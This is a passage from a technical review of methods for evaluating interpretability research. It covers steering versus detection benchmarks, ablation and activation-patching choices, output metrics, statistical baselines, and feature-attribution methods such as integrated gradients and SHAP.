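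| Method | Detection (0 to 1) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between the mean activations with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both uses | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE feature chosen for its detection score on the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Vector trained only to make the desired responses likelier | 0.912 | 0.026 |
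| Main direction of differences between random pairs of activations | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| SAE feature chosen by its existing label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Main direction of variation among examples with the concept | 0.652 | 0.105 |

The linear probe ranks second of nine for detection and eighth for steering. The rank correlation between the two columns is about 0.33, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The two SAE rows are the most direct evidence that the uses differ, because only the choice of feature changed between them. Choosing features for their detection score raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917, but steering fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157.

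The earlier two-concept example suggests one reason the probe steers worse than the difference in means. If c₁ and c₂ vary independently, the difference in means is (1, 0), which changes only c₁. The probe's direction is (1, −1), which also changes c₂. Real activations are much messier, but the same problem can arise whenever a probe uses one concept to cancel out another.

High detection scores are also weak evidence about the network. A classifier that used only the word counts of each text, and no activations, scored 0.914. Wu and colleagues attribute this to statistical biases in generated text. Different models wrote the positive and ordinary negative examples, so a detector may succeed partly by recognising which model wrote a text, although the hard negatives limit this.

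There are other reasons not to treat the scores as a general ranking. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) criticises AxBench for taking its concepts from SAE descriptions instead of explicit definitions of behaviour. *Steerable by Design* (2026) notes that the model that wrote the training examples also judged the steered answers, which could favour methods that learn to imitate that model's style. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) keeps the 500 concepts but trains on pairs of responses to the same instruction, one with the concept and one without. It also tests whether steering carries over to prompts in other languages.

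The low SAE scores depended partly on how Wu and colleagues labelled and chose the features, and they had warned that the automatic labels were often shallow. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) labelled features with user-assigned tags from posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. They matched each feature to the tag whose posts it best distinguished, removed features with little effect on the output, and kept the 50 best matches. They also set the steering strength separately for each feature. SAE steering then came close to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains relatively few parameters and scored 0.615 in AxBench, but it remained behind prompting. The comparison favours SAEs somewhat, because Jørgensen and Hansen's procedure selected concepts that the SAE already captured well, while Wu and colleagues fixed their concepts in advance. Still, it shows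 that SAEs contain features that steer much better than the original scores suggested.

### Whether counterfactual claims are out of reach

Some uses, such as investigating a single harmful answer, depend on counterfactual claims. Joshi and colleagues consider such claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. They count claims of necessity as counterfactual, because "the model needed this component for this answer" implies that the answer would have changed without it.

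Other researchers describe networks in ways that make counterfactual questions look easy to answer. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) notes that a fixed input and a fixed intervention determine every activation and the output. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) likewise defines the output under an intervention for a single given context. Geiger and colleagues leave probability out of their theory because they treat networks as deterministic. The *Dead Salmons* paper treats a network and its input distribution as a complete causal model, which already determines the answers to counterfactual questions.

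This view seems right for raw activations. Joshi and colleagues take a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and ask what it would have written if layer 5 had held its activations for "The Colosseum is in". Rerunning the same pass with those values gives the exact answer, provided the researcher saves and reuses any random draw that picked the next word.

Joshi and colleagues are right, however, that a counterfactual question must specify what stays fixed. Suppose the input to the OR network is 1, so both units are 1, and someone asks what the output would have been if A had been 0. Overwriting A leaves B at 1, so the output is still 1. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) instead changes the input and lets the unmodified network compute the rest. Here A can be 0 only if the input is 0, which makes B and the output 0 as well. Both answers are exact, but overwriting A tests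 its role given everything else in the run, while changing the input shows what normally accompanies a change in A.

An exact counterfactual does not always identify what caused the output either. According to *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024), counterfactual tests systematically miss causes when several similar causes operate at once, as A and B do here.

Causal questions about human concepts are harder to answer. Suppose a layer holds two values. In all the available data, toxic requests give (1, 1) and harmless ones give (0, 0), and the model refuses whenever the second value is 1. A researcher wants to know whether the model would have complied with a certain toxic request if it had not recognised the toxicity. Setting the first value to 0 doesn't change the refusal, but setting the second to 0 makes the model comply. The researcher can compute both results exactly, but nothing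 in the data shows which value amounts to recognising toxicity.

More varied prompts could settle this. Suppose harmless requests that mention a demographic group give (0, 1), and toxic requests that mention no group give (1, 0). The first value then follows toxicity and the second follows the mention of a group. In that case, the model would still have refused the original request without recognising its toxicity, because the request mentions a group. Joshi and colleagues' demand for controlled supervision is justified here, because the answer depended on prompts that separate the two concepts, and knowing every weight in the network would not have supplied the labels.

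Geiger and colleagues' interchange interventions link concepts to activations more systematically. But *Dead Salmons* notes that two incompatible algorithms can both score highly. A counterfactual about a concept is therefore only as reliable as the evidence linking that concept to particular activations.

### Whether success on a practical task is enough

Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) propose a different standard in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. As Joshi and colleagues summarise it, researchers should choose proxy tasks where success would mean progress towards their real goal, and judge methods by results on those tasks. Improving an internal measure, such as an SAE's reconstruction error, would not count as progress. The case for this standard is strong, since a method can do well on internal measures without being useful for anything.

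Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy supports a wider conclusion only if it rules out explanations that would also succeed on the proxy but fail at the real goal. They cite a study in which probes built on SAE features failed when the data changed. *Dead Salmons* largely shares the pragmatic outlook but argues that practical tests should include measures of uncertainty and comparisons with networks that lack the relevant mechanism. Otherwise a method may score well for reasons unrelated to what the network learned.

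A monitor that will see only the kinds of prompt in its test set can be useful even if nobody knows which explanation of why it works is correct. Rival explanations that agree on all those prompts make no difference to its users. A rival explanation matters only if it predicts that the monitor will fail somewhere within its intended use. If the monitor will also face unfamiliar or hostile prompts, its score on ordinary ones is weak evidence about which of these explanations is true.

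AxBench illustrates both positions. Its finding that prompting steered much better than SAEs, with the features and labels then available, was useful to developers. But the low SAE scores had at least two possible explanations: the SAEs may have lacked features that steer well, or the labels may have identified the wrong features. Better labels should raise the scores only if the second explanation is right. Jørgensen and Hansen's experiment favours that explanation, at least for the concepts they selected.

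Hullman (2026), in *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory*, argues that "concrete task" needs a precise definition before anyone can interpret a score. A task consists of an unknown state s, the possible actions a, the information a person sees, and a rule u(a, s) that scores each action. The evaluator must also know how the information and the state go together in the data. One can then calculate how much the information could help an ideal decision-maker:

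V = E[maxₐ E(u(a, s) | information)] − maxₐ E(u(a, s))

The first term is the best average score possible with the information, and the second is the best score possible knowing only how common each state is. Suppose auditors must decide whether developers trained a model on toxic text, and 90% of the models are clean. An auditor who calls every model clean is right 90% of the time. If an ideal auditor could reach only 92% using the prompts and outputs, V is two percentage points, so a study on this task could hardly distinguish a good explanation from a useless one.

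Hullman adds that changing the explanation method usually doesn't raise the ceiling. An explanation computed from information that the ideal decision-maker already has gives them no new information, although it may help real people get closer to the ceiling. This holds when the model is fixed and known, but it seems less certain for the audit, where the auditor doesn't know how the developers trained the model. Two models can give the same answers to the same prompts but have different activations, so an explanation based on activations could reveal something about training that the prompts and outputs do not.

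User studies can also go wrong when researchers score participants by a different rule from the one in the instructions. Someone told to avoid false alarms will look incompetent if researchers count only missed cases.

A practical test therefore needs room for a good method to improve on the baseline, and cases where the rival explanations predict different results. For the toxicity monitor, these cases would include harmless requests that mention demographic groups, which a detector of group names would wrongly flag.

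## Choosing the variables, the intervention and the baseline

Every test of a causal claim depends on several decisions: what the variables mean, which part of the network to change, what to put in its place, how to measure the effect and what to compare it with. For example, anyone who writes test cases for a toxicity monitor must first decide which requests count as toxic.

### Defining the variables

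Reber argues that causal inference cannot supply its own variables, so people have to use judgement to define them. The epidemiologist Miguel Hernán similarly argued that the question "does obesity cause death?" has no definite answer until someone specifies how people's weight would change and over what period. For example, exercise and illness can both make people thinner, with very different effects on their health.

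"Making a request toxic" is a vague description of an intervention. It could mean adding an insult to a harmless question, or turning the question into a request for help with harassing someone. If the model answers the first and refuses the second, the results don't contradict each other, because the two experiments made different changes.

Reber's remedy is to describe each variable in plain language, have a language model judge whether each text fits the description, and have people check a sample of its judgements. Someone who disagrees with the definition can then read a hundred examples and propose better wording. Reber thinks publishing this procedure matters more than publishing the code. The human check also gives a rough error rate. If people disagree with the judge on 8 of 100 randomly chosen texts, the true rate of disagreement is probably between 4% and 15%. Errors at that rate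 could hide a small effect, or produce a false one if they are more common in one group of texts than in another.

Reber argues that unsupervised methods, which look for patterns without labels, also have this problem, because someone still chooses the data, how to represent it, and what constraints the patterns must satisfy. The only way to tell whether those choices were sensible is to check the results on examples where the right answer is already clear. This applies to SAEs, whose training favours few active features whether or not those features match anything people care about.

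However, "subjective" is too strong a word for some variables, such as whether a model's next word is "Mary", which researchers can check without a judge. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also points out that once researchers have fixed the questions, the admissible explanations and the measure of error, which explanation does best is an objective matter. People may agree on what an experiment found even if they disagree about whether its definition of toxicity is useful.

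### Choosing which part of the network to change

Researchers must also match each concept to a part of the network, and Mueller and colleagues recommend choosing the type of component to suit the goal. A whole layer is usually too coarse for an explanation. All the network's information passes through it, so replacing its entire output with values from another prompt has the same effect as entering the other prompt. Layers are more useful for narrowing down a search, and sometimes for editing a model.

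Researchers can test neurons one at a time, but if several neurons share a concept, they have to test sets of neurons, and 20 neurons form over a million sets. Models have far fewer attention heads than neurons, and heads suit tasks that depend on how words relate to each other. But when a researcher removes one head, others may compensate. Neurons and heads can both help locate a behaviour or check a hypothesis.

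Mueller and colleagues consider single directions a good starting point for explaining behaviour, because a direction can capture a concept that many neurons share. With SAE features, researchers also don't have to guess the concepts in advance. But directions found through training may misrepresent the model, and some concepts don't fit a single direction. For example, language models can represent the days of the week as points around a circle, which takes two dimensions.

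### Choosing the replacement value

A component's output on input x is the sum of its average and a part that varies with the input:

a(x) = μ + δ(x)

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains that zero ablation removes both parts of a component's output, the mean μ and the input-dependent deviation δ(x), while mean ablation removes only δ(x). Resampling ablation replaces the whole output with μ + δ(x′), the component's output on another input x′.

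The main objection to zero ablation, stated in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), is that we have no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for a component. Later layers may rely on a head's average output even if the head carries no information about the task, so removing that average can disrupt them and make an irrelevant head look important. *Thinking Sparks!* deliberately used zero ablation anyway, because it examined what happens when a group of heads is switched off completely, and because mean ablation often barely distinguished one group from another.

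Mean ablation can do more damage than zero ablation. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that setting units to their means in image-recognition networks did significantly more damage than setting them to zero. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) instead uses the constant that harms performance least, so the remaining harm is more likely to come from the missing information than from a misleading replacement.

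The choice of baseline can decide whether an effect appears. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) tested whether circuits work better on the kind of input used to extract them. Under resampling ablation, they had a small but statistically significant advantage in every model. Under mean ablation, the advantage was not significant in any model, and under zero ablation it reversed in two. The paper concludes that the advantage came from the resampled activations rather than from real specialisation.

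The toy network from earlier, in which h₁ and h₂ each copy the input x and the output is y = h₁ OR h₂, shows how such disagreements arise. Setting h₁ to 0 never changes y, because h₂ still equals x. But if x is equally likely to be 0 or 1, replacing h₁ with its value from a randomly chosen input changes y with probability ½ × ½ = ¼. The change happens when the current input is 0 and the randomly chosen input is 1.

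Mean ablation sets h₁ to 0.5, a value that no input produces, so the result depends on how the network computes OR. Suppose the network outputs 1 whenever h₁ + h₂ exceeds a threshold. Thresholds of 0.4 and 0.6 both give the correct output for every combination of 0s and 1s. With a threshold of 0.4, mean ablation changes y from 0 to 1 whenever x = 0, which is half of all cases, but with a threshold of 0.6 it never changes y. The results therefore imply that h₁ matters only in the network with the lower threshold, even though both networks give the same output on every input.

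Mueller and colleagues describe a general trade-off between two kinds of replacement. Replacing a component's value with a constant detects any component that affects performance, including those irrelevant to the behaviour being tested. In a test of whether a model chooses "is" or "are", for instance, it might detect a neuron that only recognises the word "dog". Taking the replacement from a matched prompt, such as "The keys" for "The key", detects only components that respond to that difference, but misses others that the task needs.

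### Two directions of patching

With a matched pair of prompts, a researcher can copy activations from either run into the other. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) calls the two directions "denoising" and "noising". Denoising copies activations from a clean run, in which the model shows the behaviour, into a corrupted run, in which it doesn't, and tests which activations can restore the behaviour. Noising copies activations from the corrupted run into the clean one and tests which replacements break the behaviour.

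In the toy network, let the clean input be 1 and the corrupted input be 0. The table compares the OR rule with an AND rule, which gives 1 only if both h₁ and h₂ are 1.

| Change to h₁ | How often y changes under OR | How often y changes under AND |
|---|---|---|
| Set to 0, both inputs equally likely | 0% | 50% |
| Set to 1, both inputs equally likely | 50% | 0% |
| Value from a random input, both inputs equally likely | 25% | 25% |
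| Denoising: copy the 1 into the run with x = 0 | Always | Never |
| Noising: copy the 0 into the run with x = 1 | Never | Always |

Random replacement shows that h₁ matters under both rules, but it averages over the two directions, so the directions have to be reported separately to distinguish the rules. Heimersheim and Nanda note that real networks can contain both structures, with backup heads resembling OR and a head that depends on an earlier head resembling AND.

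Denoising can also miss a component that the model needs. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron combines the two words. Restoring only the neuron's clean value restores the answer, because that value already reflects the head's output. A researcher who used only denoising could therefore overlook the head, which noising would reveal.

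The choice of corrupted prompt matters as much as the direction of patching. If the prompts are "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of", patching cannot find components that only establish that the answer is a country, because both prompts have a country as the answer. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, give an example from indirect object identification, a standard task in which the model must complete a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". When they changed the second "John", patching missed most of the three main heads that copy the correct name to the output. When they changed the first "John" and "Mary" instead, almost every version of the method found all three.

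### States the network never reaches

Interventions can put a network into a state that no prompt would produce, and its behaviour there may reveal little about how it normally works. Zhang and Nanda found signs of this when they corrupted prompts to GPT-2 small in two ways, by swapping one name for another and by adding random noise to a name's numerical representation. On clean prompts, the name-copying heads gave the correct name 58% of their attention on average. After a swap, they worked normally, attending to whichever name was now correct. After noise was added, they divided their attention, with 26% on one name and 21% on the other.

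Restoring an earlier group of heads to their clean values fully recovered the model's preference for the correct name when the prompt had been corrupted by swapping words, but only about half of it when the corruption was noise. The noise had apparently disrupted the mechanism as well as removing the information. Zhang and Nanda therefore recommended swapping words where possible, because that produces a prompt the model could ordinarily receive.

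The later paper *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple proof that combining activations from natural prompts can produce an unnatural state. Suppose a network's activations always lie within a circle of radius r centred on the origin. Taking the first coordinate from (r, 0) and the second from (0, r) gives (r, r), which is r√2 from the centre and therefore outside the circle. Similarly, in the toy network, copying h₁ = 1 into a run with x = 0 creates (1, 0), a combination that never occurs naturally.

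But that combination also showed that h₁ can produce the output, so researchers should not reject every unnatural state. Grant and colleagues call a departure from natural states harmless if it does not affect later layers. They call it "pernicious" if it activates a hidden pathway that the network does not normally use, because the intervention may then produce the expected answer through the wrong mechanism.

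Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether researchers can recognise such cases. They planted hidden pathways in four language models and kept them inactive on all the test prompts, so they knew exactly which interventions relied on these pathways. Measuring the distance between an altered activation and its nearest natural neighbours did not help identify these interventions. On a task about gendered pronouns, this measure did worse than chance in every model.

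A better test keeps later neurons within the range they have in ordinary runs with the same output, and measures how much of the effect disappears. It worked well when the hidden pathway pushed individual neurons out of their usual range, but was unreliable when only the combination of values was unusual. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions appeared to rely on out-of-range activity. In unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% for one kind of intervention, which searched for an effective direction while avoiding the places most likely to hold the real signal. The danger seems greatest when the intervention is optimised for success, though the test may have missed pathways that stay within the normal range.

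### Measuring the effect on the output

Zhang and Nanda and Heimersheim and Nanda generally prefer the logit difference. A logit is the raw score a model gives to a possible next token before converting the scores to probabilities. In the example about John and Mary, the logit difference is

LD = logit(Mary) − logit(John)

Zhang and Nanda rescale the effect of restoring an activation so that 0 means no recovery and 1 means full recovery:

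(LD_patched − LD_corrupted) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupted)

This measure ignores components that make all names more likely, and it gives partial credit to components that help without changing the final answer, which accuracy would miss. Accuracy is better suited to a final test of whether the model still gets the answer right.

Measuring a component's effect as a change in probability can exaggerate or hide the effect. If only two answers are possible, a component that raises the logit difference from −1 to 1 raises the probability of the correct answer from 27% to 73%. If the component instead raises the logit difference from 4 to 6, the probability rises only from 98.2% to 99.8%, although the component adds 2 to the logit difference in both cases.

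Using probability as the metric can also miss components that work against the correct answer. In one of Zhang and Nanda's experiments, the corrupted model gave the correct name a probability of only 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03. They counted a head as harmful only if patching it lowered the probability by at least 0.027. Patching one head known to push against the correct name lowered it by 0.022, so they detected that head with the logit difference but not with probability.

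The logit difference can also make damage look like partial recovery. A corrupted model often strongly favours the wrong answer, and a patch that simply damages the model can weaken this preference. Checking the two logits separately shows whether the correct answer's logit rose or the wrong answer's fell.

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the model's probabilities for all possible next tokens. If P is the clean distribution and Q the altered one, it is the sum of P log(P/Q) over the tokens. It detects changes in either direction, including many unrelated to the task. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) also reports infinite KL values where the computer rounded very small probabilities to zero.

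*The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (2026) examined the scores that a common software library gives to connections in GPT-2 small at standard 32-bit precision. For indirect object identification, 19.3% of the scores were either negative, which is mathematically impossible, or wrong by more than 10%, compared with 45.8% for a number-comparison task. Most of the affected scores were tiny, so the ranking of the connections hardly changed. The errors therefore matter little for finding the most important connections, but they make it unsafe to interpret a small score by itself.

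Heimersheim and Nanda advise computing several metrics, since this takes little extra compute once the model has run. Which metric matters most should still depend on the intended use. A developer who wants fewer harmful answers needs to know how often the model refuses, even if the logit difference was better for finding the relevant heads.

### Comparing the result with chance

The effect of one intervention on one prompt is exact, so it may seem odd to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* does so because researchers test only some prompts and some interventions, and another sample might have led them to a different explanation. The paper defines the risk of an explanation e as its average error over the questions it should answer:

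L(e) = E[D(the network's answer to q, e's answer to q)]

Here q is a question such as "what happens to the output if this head is set to zero?", D measures the error, and the average is over a stated distribution of questions. If even the best explanation of one kind has a high risk, that kind of explanation doesn't suit the network. For example, an explanation that uses a single direction for the days of the week might fail in this way.

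The comparison with networks that lack the relevant mechanism, which the paper also recommends, can be a formal test. Researchers apply the same method to randomised copies of the network. If T is the score for the real network and B is the number of copies, then

p = (1 + number of copies that score at least T) / (B + 1)

If none of 20 randomised copies scores as high as the real network, p = 1/21, or about 0.048. Using randomised copies as the baseline instead of guessing can change the conclusion. In the language model BERT, classifiers trained on each layer detected whether film reviews were positive much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than classifiers trained on 100 randomised copies.

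The baseline should match the claim being tested. Randomising all the weights tests whether training made any difference. Keeping the initial word representations and randomising only the later layers tests whether those layers add anything to the representations. Shuffling the labels tests whether the method can find a pattern where none exists. Many of these comparisons need no retraining and little compute.

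*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that many past improvements to interpretability methods, such as limiting the complexity of probes, were themselves statistical remedies, so improving the methods is not always an alternative to adding statistics. It exempts exploratory work, which aims to suggest hypotheses rather than test them. It also acknowledges that beating a random network is a weak test. A claim that a particular head produces refusal still needs a comparison with other heads in the same trained network.

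Even that comparison can mislead if the researcher uses the same prompts to choose a head and to test it. Suppose a researcher ablates each of the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small in turn, picks the one with the largest effect and compares it with 20 random others. Its effect will be larger than the other 20 even if the differences between heads are only sampling noise, so the formula will always give 0.048. In a fair test, the researcher chooses the head on one set of prompts, then measures it and the other 20 on a new set.

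### New prompts and new distributions

A result from held-out prompts, which played no part in choosing the explanation, still depends on which prompts were sampled. Researchers can estimate this uncertainty with the bootstrap. They draw many new samples from their prompts, allowing duplicates, and recompute the result for each one. If 500 prompts come from only ten sentence templates, they should resample whole templates, because prompts from the same template are nearly identical. Resampling individual prompts would make the result look much more certain than it is.

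Held-out prompts of the same kind don't show whether a result applies to other kinds. Mueller and colleagues note that few studies test this, partly because it may require carefully chosen examples. In the toy network, if a proportion p of inputs are 1, replacing h₁ with its value from a random input changes the output with probability

p(1 − p)

This is 25% when p is one half, 9% when p is 0.9, and zero when every input is 1, even though the network is the same in each case. Similarly, a researcher who swaps a component's activations only between requests that the model refuses may see no effect and wrongly conclude that the component plays no part in refusal.

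The 25% figure alone is not enough to predict the effect for a different mix of inputs, but we can calculate the effect for any mix if we know that y = h₁ OR h₂ and this rule still holds.

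## Testing what in the input an output depends on

To find out whether its lending model relies on postcodes, a bank only needs to run the model on applications with the postcodes changed. An outside auditor could run the same test.

An input claim doesn't describe the internal mechanism, such as which layer uses the postcode or whether the network combines it with income first. Editing the network to ignore postcodes therefore requires further tests.

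Changing one entry on a form is easy, but finding which of a thousand words in a prompt matter is harder, as is changing a property such as politeness, which does not depend on any single word. Attribution methods score many parts of an input at once, while tests of concept effects deal with properties of a whole text.

### How attribution methods score an input

Let f(x) be the output to explain, such as the score for approving a loan. The gradient ∂f/∂xᵢ is the rate at which the output changes when feature i changes slightly. It can be close to zero even for a feature that raised the score a lot, if the score has since levelled off. Integrated gradients (IG) addresses this by choosing a baseline input x′ and adding up the gradients on a straight line from x′ to x:

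IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

SHAP scores features using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. It starts with every feature absent, adds the features one at a time, and records how much the output changes when feature i is added. Feature i's score is the average of this change over all possible orders. LIME makes altered copies of the input, runs the model on them, and fits a linear model to the results, using its weights as the scores.

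A network usually cannot run with a feature missing, so SHAP needs a value to replace it. IG needs a baseline, and LIME needs a rule for altering the input. The two-feature model f = x₁x₂ shows how much these choices matter. At the input (2, 3), its output is 6.

| Method | Choice | Scores for x₁ and x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | None | 3 and 2 |
| IG or SHAP | Baseline (0, 0) | 3 and 3 |
| IG or SHAP | Baseline (0, 3) | 6 and 0 |
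| LIME | Small random changes to each feature | 3 and 2 |
| LIME | Set each feature to 0 half the time | 3 and 3 |

With the baseline (0, 3), x₂ gets no credit because it already has its baseline value. None of these scores is a mistake, since each measures something slightly different. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, trace many disagreements between methods to such choices and ask researchers to report those choices. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

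When a model generates text, each word it produces becomes part of the input for the next, so an evaluator must also choose whether those words can receive credit. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, gives the example of a model that translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". If every earlier word can receive credit, most of the credit for "noir" goes to "Le chien est". If only the prompt can receive credit, most of it goes to "black". In an experiment with 120 factual questions, the model's own earlier words received 29% of the total credit and the question received 25%. The question also influenced those earlier words, so its 25% share doesn't mean it had little effect.

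### Association or intervention

Sarpong and Commey class most attribution methods, including all gradient methods, as associational, but they describe one common version of SHAP as a hard intervention. The two versions of SHAP show where their classification is open to question.

Suppose income x₁ and postcode x₂ are each coded as 0 or 1, with both values equally common, and the two always match in the bank's data. The model uses only income, so f = x₁. For an applicant with (1, 1), marginal SHAP gives income 0.5 and postcode 0, because it replaces an absent feature with a value drawn independently of the other features. Conditional SHAP averages the output over people who share the applicant's values for the features already present. Everyone with postcode 1 also has income 1, so adding the postcode first raises the expected output from 0.5 to 1. Averaging over both orders of adding the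 features gives income and postcode 0.25 each, although the model ignores the postcode.

The conditional version measures association, and it would mislead the bank. The marginal version intervenes on the model's inputs. A gradient also describes the effect of a change to an input, but a very small one. Karimi (2026) notes in *Explainable AI is Causality in Disguise* that some researchers interpret attributions as estimates of local causal effects.

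Calling these methods associational makes more sense when the question is about the world. If an applicant actually earned more, their savings would probably grow too, and changing only the income on the form leaves that out. The bank is asking about the model, so it needs interventions on the model's input, which marginal SHAP provides. But a SHAP score averages the effects of many interventions, so it need not predict the result of any particular one.

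The marginal version also requires running the model on combinations that never occur, such as an income of 1 with a postcode of 0. Madsen and colleagues, who developed Steerling-8B, count an attribution as faithful only if the model has been trained to handle the altered inputs. Most models get no such training, so their response to a prompt with words blanked out may be weak evidence of how they treat ordinary prompts.

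### Whether the scores depend on what the model learned

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo et al. (2018) proposed a check for attribution methods that highlight the important parts of an image. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back, and compared the new highlights with the old. If a method explains what the network learned, its highlights should change when the learned weights are replaced.

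Plain gradients passed, as did GradCAM, which uses the gradients at the last convolutional layer, a late stage of an image network. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as it works back through the network, produced almost the same picture no matter how many layers were random. Its pictures resembled those of an edge detector, a program that finds outlines without any training. IG gave a mixed result. Its highlights still looked like the original bird, but their signs were no longer related to the original ones, so a person judging by eye would have missed the change. In a second check, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on shuffled labels, and the IG maps again kept the visible structure of the image.

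Later work suggested that the check is less decisive than it first seemed. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result depends on the images. Guided Backpropagation also passed when each image contained several objects and only one determined the label. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) found that methods that remove features and rerun the model pass reliably.

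The result of a weight-randomisation check also depends on how similarity is measured. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), a study of medical image classifiers, randomising the weights left one set of maps with a cosine similarity of 0.963 to the originals, which suggests almost no change. But the areas marked as the most important tenth of the image before and after randomisation overlapped by only 10.9%, when chance would give 10%. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) still uses the randomisation check, but only to supplement other tests.

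If a method fails the check, that is a good reason not to use it to debug a model. Passing is only weak evidence for the method, because one that turned the weights into meaningless numbers would also pass.

### Whether the scores predict what the model will do

IG and SHAP are popular partly because they satisfy two mathematical conditions, completeness and linearity. Completeness means that the scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline. Linearity means that if the model adds up separate functions of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that methods with both properties can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves near a given input.

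A feature's score can satisfy completeness without showing whether a small increase in the feature would raise or lower the output. Let f(x) = x and g(x) = 4x − 3x² be two models with a single feature. Both give 0 at the baseline x = 0 and 1 at the input x = 1, so completeness requires the feature's score to equal the difference, 1, in both. But a small increase in x from 1 raises f and lowers g, since their slopes there are 1 and −2. If x were an applicant's income, the applicant could not tell from a score of 1 whether earning slightly more would help.

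The general proof uses the same idea. For any two kinds of behaviour near an input, two models can behave in these different ways and still receive the same score if their behaviour further away is adjusted. If a user's test flags a behaviour in a proportion s of cases where it is present, then in the worst case the test also flags it in at least a proportion s of cases where it is absent. The theorem applies to model classes flexible enough to contain such pairs, including ordinary neural networks.

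The result applies only to complete and linear methods, which is narrower than Sarpong and Commey's description of it as ruling out any attribution method that meets a few reasonable requirements. Bilodeau and colleagues show that the plain gradient, for example, does answer questions about sufficiently small changes. The result is also a worst case, so IG and SHAP could still work well on the models people train. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this by training ten networks on each of eight datasets and checking whether the scores could be used to tell which direction to change a feature and whether the output was sensitive to that feature. IG and SHAP performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

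*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof of a different limit. When some features are collinear (they rise and fall together), no ranking of all the features can be both faithful and stable. Equally accurate models may rely on different members of a correlated pair, so a faithful ranking must change between models. This matters more to a bank that retrains its model every month than to someone studying one fixed network.

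Attribution methods can have these problems even when they agree with each other. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, applied several methods to SAE features in GPT-2 small during sentiment classification. The methods' scores correlated with each other at 0.42 to 0.80 but agreed poorly with the effects of intervening on the features. Xie and Al-Moubayed recommend testing separately whether scores identify the most important features and whether they give the right direction of effect.

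Bilodeau and colleagues propose defining the question precisely and running the model many times. They calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect a model's response to a ten-pixel watermark more than 90% of the time with no false alarms, provided the output cannot change by more than the input does. Attribution scores can still suggest which features to test first.

### The effect of a concept

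Many input claims concern a concept, such as sentiment or length, that affects a whole text. Let W = 1 if a text has the concept and W = 0 if it doesn't. If Y(1) and Y(0) are two versions of a text that differ only in the concept, and R is the model's output, the average effect is

E[R(Y(1)) − R(Y(0))]

In medicine, nobody can observe the same patient both with and without a treatment. A model is easier to study because researchers can run it on both versions of a text, but someone has to write the missing version. This is difficult because changing one concept in a text can change others. For example, a writer who makes a complaint positive may also make it shorter and more polite. People also have to decide first what the concept means, which no statistical method can determine.

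For *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) paid people to edit 2,299 restaurant reviews, changing the opinion of the food, service, noise or ambiance and nothing else. For example, "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" might become "Terrible lobster, excellent decor, but rude waiter". The dataset has 15,089 texts in total. Five people labelled each text, and for 99% of the edits, a majority agreed that the edit had achieved its goal.

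The pairs directly measure what a model responds to. Changing the food from bad to good raised the rating predicted by BERT, an early language model, by 1.90 stars on average, and raised people's ratings by 1.84. The same change in service raised BERT's rating by 1.42 stars and people's by 0.98, so BERT appears to give service more weight than people do.

Abraham and colleagues then tested whether six explanation methods could predict these effects without seeing the edited versions. Most did worse than a simple baseline that finds another real review with the desired opinions and compares the model's outputs on the two reviews. The benchmark covers only one task, and paying people to edit thousands of texts is expensive. Language models can edit the texts much more cheaply, but they introduce their own errors.

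### How RATE corrects for imperfect rewriting

*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) examines how far reward models' scores depend on concepts such as helpfulness, sentiment and length. Reward models score a language model's answers during training so that it learns to give better ones. The naive method compares the average score of texts that have a concept with the average score of those that don't. If negative reviews also contain more typos, this method attributes the effect of the typos to sentiment.

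GPT-4o was asked to rewrite each text with the opposite sentiment and change nothing else, which seems like a better method, but it also corrected typos and tidied the formatting. Comparing the tested model's outputs on an original and its rewrite therefore also measures the effect of these unwanted changes.

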